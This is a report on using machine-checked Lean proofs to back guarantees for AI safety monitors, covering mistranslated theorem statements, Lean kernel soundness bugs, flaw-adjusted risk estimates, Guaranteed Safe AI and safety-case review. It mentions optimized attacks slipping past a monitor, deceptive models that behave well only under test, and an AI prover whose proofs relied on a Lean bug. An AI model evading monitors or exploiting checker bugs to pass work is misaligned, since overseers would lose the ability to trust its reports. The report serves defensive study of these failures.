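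Take the monitor that triples its evidence after every flagged action and raises an alarm at 20. With M = 3 and a drift of one percentage point, the expected factor can be 1.03. The limit on false alarms over 100 actions then rises from 5% to

5% × 1.03^100 ≈ 96%

The proof is still valid, but a company could hardly use the result. The company would have to show that the drift is much smaller, which requires data rather than a proof.

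For most monitors, any useful bound on misses against every possible attacker would be false. In AISI's study, optimized attacks got past a monitor that had caught almost all of the standard ones. A theorem therefore has to restrict what attackers can do, and the known restrictions don't describe attackers well. For instance, robustness certificates cover small changes to an input, but an attacker can write a different program that does the same damage.

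Lean also needs a definition of every term in a theorem, and nobody has a mathematical definition of sabotage or deception by an AI agent. The theorems about calibrated thresholds avoid this problem by treating "dangerous" as a label that people have already given each case. Lean can then prove a limit on how often the monitor misses cases with that label, whether or not the labels are right.

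## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

A company that relies on a Lean proof for a monitor still needs the formal statement to mean what the engineers intended and Lean itself to be free of bugs. The deployed software also has to match the software in the theorem, and the theorem's assumptions have to hold in use.

### How often experts mistranslate a theorem

The best figures on mistranslation come from pure mathematics. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They translated the statements but not the proofs. They reviewed every statement themselves, then ran three rounds of AI audits, two with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

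The audits found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers. For 11 papers (22%), they found mistakes in the team's translation, which experts had written and other experts had reviewed. If the 50 papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 12% to 36%. But the team started with the easiest statements, and 36 of the 50 have the lowest of five difficulty ratings. Harder statements need more new definitions, so experts may well mistranslate them more often.

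In the other seven cases, the paper itself left out an assumption that the theorem needs. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, a 2021 theorem bounds a probability above by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is the size of a set. If ℓ is 1, the bound is zero, but the probability is always positive, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

Browning and colleagues fixed all the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since. They also give figures for FormalConjectures, a larger collection of mostly open problems. By October 2, 2026, it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several fixes and others may still be wrong.

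### False statements and unfinished proofs

If a mistranslation makes a statement false, Lean at least won't accept a proof of it, unless Lean has a bug. *AI4SLT*, which presents a Lean library for learning theory, reports catching three false statements that had survived several rounds of AI review.

One of them concerned the *covering number* N(r), the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover a set. The statement needed a limit on how much this number grows when the radius is halved, but it assumed only that the set is totally bounded, meaning that N(r) is finite for every radius.

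That isn't enough. Suppose we have 1,000 points, each at a distance of 1.5 from all the others, and center the balls on these points. One ball of radius 2 covers everything, so N(2) = 1. A ball of radius 1 covers only its own center, so N(1) = 1,000. The same construction works with any finite number of points, so total boundedness can't limit the growth.

The AI agent never proved the three statements. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The team recommends rechecking a statement whenever its proof stays unfinished for long.

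A wrong definition can cause the same trouble much later. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a logic textbook. One of the book's rules allows a step from "x has this property" to "everything has this property" only if nothing has been assumed about x. Without that condition, someone could assume that one action is harmful and conclude that all actions are.

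An agent left out the condition at the end of a long definition. Lean accepted the definition, since a definition isn't a claim that could be false. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. In other cases, they built workarounds on a false statement, and people had to undo all of them.

### True statements that mean too little

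Mistranslations are more dangerous when the formal statement is true but weaker than the original, because Lean will accept a proof of it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof.

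In the extreme case, a theorem is *vacuous*, which means that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose an engineer mistypes a number, so that a theorem covers monitors with a miss rate both below 1% and above 10%. No such monitor exists, so there can be no counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof that all such monitors catch every attack as well as a proof that they all miss every attack.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a vacuous theorem in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI provers. The problem was about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. To express "shortest", the translator required that no smaller number be a period, but this included zero, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could solve the problem by pointing out the contradiction.

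Lean's arithmetic creates similar traps. Lean gives values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. It sets 2/0 to 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 to 0. If a theorem defines the observed miss rate as misses divided by dangerous cases, an untested monitor has a miss rate of 0/0 = 0 and so satisfies the condition "at most 1%".

Formal statements about averages can mislead in the same way. *AI4SLT* notes that Lean assigns the value 0 to any integral that doesn't properly exist. So if rare disasters are so severe that the average harm is infinite, a formal statement that the average harm is at most 5 can be true. The library's theorems avoid this by including as hypotheses the necessary conditions that textbooks usually leave out.

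Ammanamanchi and colleagues built automatic checkers for these traps and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was faulty, for instance because it was unprovable or vacuous. Half of the 398 involved unproved axioms in a single benchmark. Several versions contain the same problems and many warnings are harmless, so these counts are not an error rate.

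### A Lean proof that differs from the written proof

A correct formal statement can still give readers too much confidence in the paper that goes with it. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ.

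One difference is in a lemma that limits how rough the solution of an auxiliary equation can be. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written version requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest results in the Lean code require m + 5, so Lean checked a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. The written proof adds up terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power. An estimate of the fluid's pressure also differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

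Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, though they accept that it establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. As an example, they gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

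For someone who needs only the final theorem, any valid proof will do. The difference matters if engineers take a lemma or a constant from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different one. (KAPPA's prover has to follow the printed argument for this reason.)

The paper also proves that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might define n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a number exists. A translator can write this definition in Lean without finding out, because Lean defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. But the theorem concerns translators that must handle every possible text, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers fail.

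Bastounis and colleagues also describe a dispute over a much larger translation. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community objected in an online discussion. Jack McCarthy examined one book, for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry and wrote that the project had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib.

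McCarthy and Nugent each judged one book, so their comments don't establish an error rate for all 26. But they show why a count of verified declarations is a poor measure of success. Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly with other AI models.

### Faults in Lean's kernel

The kernel is the part of Lean that checks every proof. A *soundness bug* in the kernel may let someone prove a contradiction, and from that any other statement. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026. People had found most of them with the help of AI.

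The best-known case began on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of what followed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28, and the developers released a fix one hour later. Lean's kernel had failed to check a parameter that a definition mentioned but didn't use, and Kumar's proof had an invalid expression there.

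Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a tool called comparator, which allows only a few approved axioms. They also recommend a second kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list three alternatives to the official one, namely nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn. The main faults that year tested both recommendations:

| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Found by | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
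| July 22 | Accepted a definition containing an undefined variable | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Did not affect comparator |
| July 28 | Skipped the check of an unused parameter | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | Fooled comparator; nanoda did not have this bug |
| September 14 | Gave answers that depended on earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| September 14 | Treated an expression as data when it couldn't tell whether it was a proof | OpenAI's internal models | Fooled nanoda; lean4lean probably not affected |
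| September 14 | Miscounted the uses of an object in memory | OpenAI's internal models | Did not affect kernels that run without Lean's own runtime |

The first September fault was in how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, which it often has to do. Its test misses some equalities, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and then treated all members of a group as equal. Its answer about A and C therefore depended on whether it had already compared them with B. A specially built proof used this to derive a contradiction. According to the release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), the kernel now stores only the answer for each pair.

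A second kernel helps, but two kernels aren't as independent as they sound. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted one invalid proof. Kumar also showed that a single proof can exploit different bugs in different kernels. According to the July 28 notes from Lean (2026), Kumar's demonstration combined the unused-parameter bug with an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. A company that rechecks a proof therefore needs up-to-date versions of both programs.

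Each fix also prompted a wider search. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list several more soundness fixes, including one for another bug that could get past comparator. The developers now turn known exploits into public tests. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* contains the trick from the false Collatz disproof, and anyone who writes a new kernel can run it.

The bugs in the table are unlikely to affect an honest proof because they require deliberately constructed input. The July 22 bug also required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and Lean (2026) says it added no new means of attack. But proofs written by AI may not count as honest input. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts, relied on an earlier bug. That bug let one of Lean's search commands report success although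 the kernel had never checked the theorem.

Faults outside the kernel can also make a false theorem look proved. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny one that Lean 4.33.1 wrongly marked as correct. The security company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The compiled code for a function that cuts pieces out of text didn't match the function's mathematical definition. Such a mismatch is dangerous when a proof relies on the output of compiled code, which Lean's command native_decide allows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise anyone who evaluates AI provers to forbid or carefully restrict that command.

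Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, acknowledges both kernel bugs and mistranslations but still wants authors to formalize any result that an AI obtained. Boldt argues that a formal proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar written argument, and easier to check. The record so far supports this, since developers usually fixed the kernel bugs quickly and anyone can recheck an old proof with the new version, whereas somebody has to reread a written proof.

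### Bugs around verified code

A verified program also depends on unverified software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found bugs in all three. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

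The same pattern appears in lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. A post on kirancodes.me describes a test of the program in April 2026 that found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One let an attacker make the program fail, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

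Suppose engineers prove that their monitor raises an alarm whenever a neural network's danger score reaches the threshold. Other code has to read the agent's action, pass it to the network and deliver the alarm. An attacker who can crash the code that reads actions may avoid the alarm without needing a low score. The theorem remains true, because it covers only actions that receive a score.

A theorem about exact numbers also does not cover rounding, which caused several robustness certificates to fail. Until August 2026, Lean's floating-point numbers had no mathematical definition, so nobody could prove much about them. Version 4.33.0 added one, and Lean can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. This makes it possible to state a certificate for the arithmetic a network actually uses.

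Even if all the software is correct, the proof doesn't show that assumptions such as exchangeability hold in use. Lean can't check whether attackers still behave as they did when the engineers collected their examples.

### What the checks cost

| What may be wrong | Check | Cost in a known case |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | Audit by an AI model | $6.86 for 92 problems |
| The formal statement | Expert review and rewriting | Six person-months for a logic textbook |
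| The kernel | Second check with an independent kernel | 2 milliseconds for a small test file |
| The surrounding code | Attack on the running system | Eight hours on one graphics processor for a privacy audit |
| The assumptions | Fresh test cases from actual use | 299 dangerous cases without a miss for a 1% limit |

The AI audit in the first row used GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. The audit costs about seven cents per problem, and the larger burden is the time people spend dismissing false alarms. The audits by Browning and colleagues suggest that newer models are worth running even after experts have reviewed a statement.

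Expert review takes far longer. Feng and colleagues spent six person-months on 341 items, or roughly three hours per item, including the time to rewrite about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. A monitor's guarantee may need only a handful of definitions, so a careful review might take only days.

The engineers can also test the formal statement by proving simple consequences of it. For the bound from 300 cases, they could define a monitor that misses each case independently with probability 0.5% and prove that it meets every hypothesis, which rules out a vacuous theorem. They could then prove that ten cases without a miss give a limit of 26%, matching the formula. An AI agent can write such proofs, and a person has to read only the short statements. Feng and colleagues' system similarly looks for counterexamples and absurd special cases before it attempts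 the main proof.

Rechecking a proof with another kernel takes almost no human work. A proof with millions of lines will take much longer to recheck than the small test file in the table, but most guarantees for monitors need only short proofs.

The time needed to attack the running system is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much unverified code there is. The eight hours in the table are Tramèr and colleagues' estimate for a small image classifier. Proofs can reduce this work by showing testers which parts they can skip. In both the 2017 study and the test of lean-zip, the bugs were outside the parts the developers had proved correct.

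Collecting and labeling fresh test cases is probably the largest recurring task. If an expert needs ten minutes to label each case, 299 dangerous cases take about 50 hours, and finding that many in ordinary use may take far longer. The company has to repeat this work whenever the agent, the monitor or the attackers change, but it can keep using the same Lean proof as long as the theorem still describes the system.

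## How much a guarantee should count in a deployment decision

Even after these checks, a company can't be certain that its monitor's guarantee holds, so it has to adjust the stated miss rate for the remaining doubt before using it to decide on deployment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable*. They had in mind asteroid impacts and particle-physics accidents, for which experts often report extremely small probabilities.

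### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters to a reader is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. P(X) is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

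For a monitor, X is a miss and A is "the guarantee holds". Suppose the company states a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee has a 5% chance of failing, and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions if it does:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.5%

This is about fifty times the stated rate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The guarantee's confidence level doesn't cover this risk, because it allows only for an unlucky sample.

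An average miss rate of 0.5% can also mislead. Over 10,000 dangerous actions, there is a 95% chance of roughly one miss and a 5% chance of roughly 1,000. The average is about 51 misses, and a company that could cope with that many might not survive 1,000.

### When a tighter bound stops helping

| Change to the example | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51% |
| Stated rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.50% |
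| 2.5% chance that the guarantee fails | 0.26% |
| 0.5% chance that the guarantee fails | 0.06% |
| Miss rate of 1% if it fails | 0.06% |
| Miss rate of 100% if it fails | 5.0% |
| Stated rate of 1% | 1.45% |

Halving the chance that the guarantee fails helps more than halving the stated miss rate whenever the chance of failure, multiplied by the miss rate after a failure, is greater than the stated rate. In the example this product is 0.5%, so a company with a stated rate of 1% should tighten the bound, while a company with a stated rate of 0.01% should look for flaws in the guarantee.

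The work required can differ just as much. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dangerous test cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The extra 270,000 cases would lower the combined rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it by 0.25 points.

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues suggest separately assessing whether its background theory is adequate, whether the model built on that theory is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a monitor with a calibrated threshold, the theory is ordinary probability, which we can take for granted. The model includes the assumption of exchangeability, and the calculations include the proof and the code.

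Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being adequate and the calculations have a 94% chance of being correct. The guarantee then has about a 25% chance of failing, and the combined miss rate is 2.5%. If machine checks raise the chance that the calculations are correct to 99.9%, the combined miss rate falls only to 2.0%. But if the model has a 99% chance of being adequate, the same checks lower the combined miss rate from 0.70% to 0.12%. Machine-checked proofs are therefore most valuable to a company that already has good reason to trust its assumptions.

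### Is the correction too pessimistic?

The 5% and the 10% are both invented. Ord and colleagues used retractions in medical research to estimate how often arguments are flawed. A statistical model estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, which seems right, because the search for counterexamples in mathematics papers found major errors in about 6%.

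Many flawed proofs have true conclusions. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives the example of Isaac Newton, who offered two proofs of the same result in probability. One listed the cases and was correct. The other was more abstract and completely wrong, and readers overlooked the error for about 250 years.

Taken alone, the rate of flawed proofs overstates q, because some flawed proofs still reach a correct result. In Lamport's data, only 11 of the 28 faulty papers had an incorrect result. If that proportion applied here, a 5% chance of a flawed proof would mean a 2% chance of a false guarantee, and the combined miss rate would be 0.21% instead of 0.51%. But proof error rates leave out cases where a correct theorem doesn't fit the deployed system, and these could push q well above 5%.

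The miss rate after a failure, f, is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. The damage varies widely in the cases covered so far. Henzi and Ziegel's error could at most double the false-alarm rate for forecasts two days ahead, whereas optimized attacks raised one monitor's miss rate at least 46-fold. The factor of fifty in the example shouldn't be taken literally, but with a stated rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the second term is larger whenever f exceeds 0.19%, which isn't a high miss rate for a monitor whose guarantee has failed.

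A company can also use testing to put an upper bound on f. Passing 299 dangerous test cases without a failure would support an f of at most 1%, whatever is wrong with the more ambitious proof, and so a combined rate of about 0.06%. That bound doesn't hold if the guarantee fails because real attacks differ from the test cases.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower than stated. That is possible in general, but when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

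The other objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can shrink the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and the combined miss rate drops to 0.035%. Two theorems that both assume exchangeability would not be independent, because one new kind of attack could defeat both.

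### A tested system with a "possibly perfect" backup

Nuclear engineers have had to decide how much credit a second safeguard deserves. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults, so the target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and may have no design faults.

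Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long people use it. Let pA be the probability that the primary system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the backup is not perfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does. Then

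probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying the two probabilities requires independence, and the failures of two ordinary systems aren't independent. A demand that causes one to fail is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more often than once in a million. Whether a system is perfect, however, doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we knew pA and pB, a failure of the primary system would give us no further information about whether the backup has a fault.

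In practice assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may not be independent. If the primary system fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and trust the backup less as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of a problem common to both systems:

probability that both fail ≤ C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. With 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, the bound is 1 in 50,000. If PA and PB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at 1 in 100,000. British assessors often impose a similar "claim limit", which means they don't accept a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system.

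A company could apply the model to an AI agent that makes payments. Suppose a learned monitor misses 1% of fraudulent payments, and a simple program with a machine-checked proof blocks every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. If the program has a 5% chance of being imperfect and C is 0.1%, the bound is 0.15%. The bound covers only payments to unapproved accounts, and for any other harm the company has only the monitor.

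Attackers may also make the monitor fail more often when the program is imperfect, which would break the independence the formula relies on. Someone who finds a hole in the program can look for payments that fool the monitor too. In the worst case, the monitor always fails when the program is imperfect, and the bound rises from 0.15% to about 5%.

Littlewood and Rushby also distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, because the specification in the proof may be wrong. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the plane's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the fuel computers was still sending correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. Littlewood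 and Rushby trace the incident to faulty requirements, so a proof that the warning computer met them would not have prevented it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification within the world model. If a full proof is not feasible, the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

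Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. They credit theory with making bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the later failure rate was under 0.4% per decade.

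Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers use such models to produce estimates, not guarantees. A proof applies to a system of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behavior. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land successfully. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

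Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because its developers still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time directly analyzing what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may contain only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. If the temperature does stay below 50 degrees, any proof that relies only on this limit also holds in reality. It is hard to find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. One commenter asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, and another dismissed it as infeasible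 for important safety properties and asked for a demonstration.

The two sides are closer on some narrower problems. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both doubt that a proof could show which DNA sequences are harmless, since that would require an accurate model of the human body. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answered that a DNA synthesis machine would only have to refuse sequences that aren't on an approved list. That is much more realistic to prove, at least for the machine's software. Biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof would not cover their mistakes.

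Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to demonstrate AI operating under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

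The programme has since become less ambitious about AI itself. Ammann, now the director, writes in the revised plan from May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized models to building general verification tools, partly because ARIA expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

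Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because there is already evidence that proofs work there. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a correctness proof, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

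### What safety cases and company rules require

To justify a deployment, a developer can write a *safety case*, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. A guarantee for a monitor would be one part of this argument.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of them necessary. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

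0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

A machine-checked proof that made one part certain would barely help, because the other six parts would each still need to be 99.1% certain. A safety case with several independent arguments for the same claim could do better.

Engineering standards for cars and aircraft specify how much rigor a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI and knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in a safety case. They recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws.

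*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such attempt. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. One of its premises was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

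DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, but the CrowdStrike failure caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's Risk Reports, which covers how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their review contains. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

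The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises to explain how the company will confirm internally, and show externally, that its safeguards are sufficient. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the framework for not specifying what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

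These provisions concern whole reports and sets of safeguards, and none seems to single out mathematical proofs for an independent check. An external reviewer might well ask for one, but a company could probably present a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 without anyone outside the company having checked the theorem behind it.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes stricter rules for published claims about the most capable models, including claims about how much risk remains after safeguards. It lists the materials that others need to evaluate each type of claim. For a monitor's guarantee, suitable materials would be the labeled cases, the code and a Lean file with the proof, so that outsiders could recheck the calculations.
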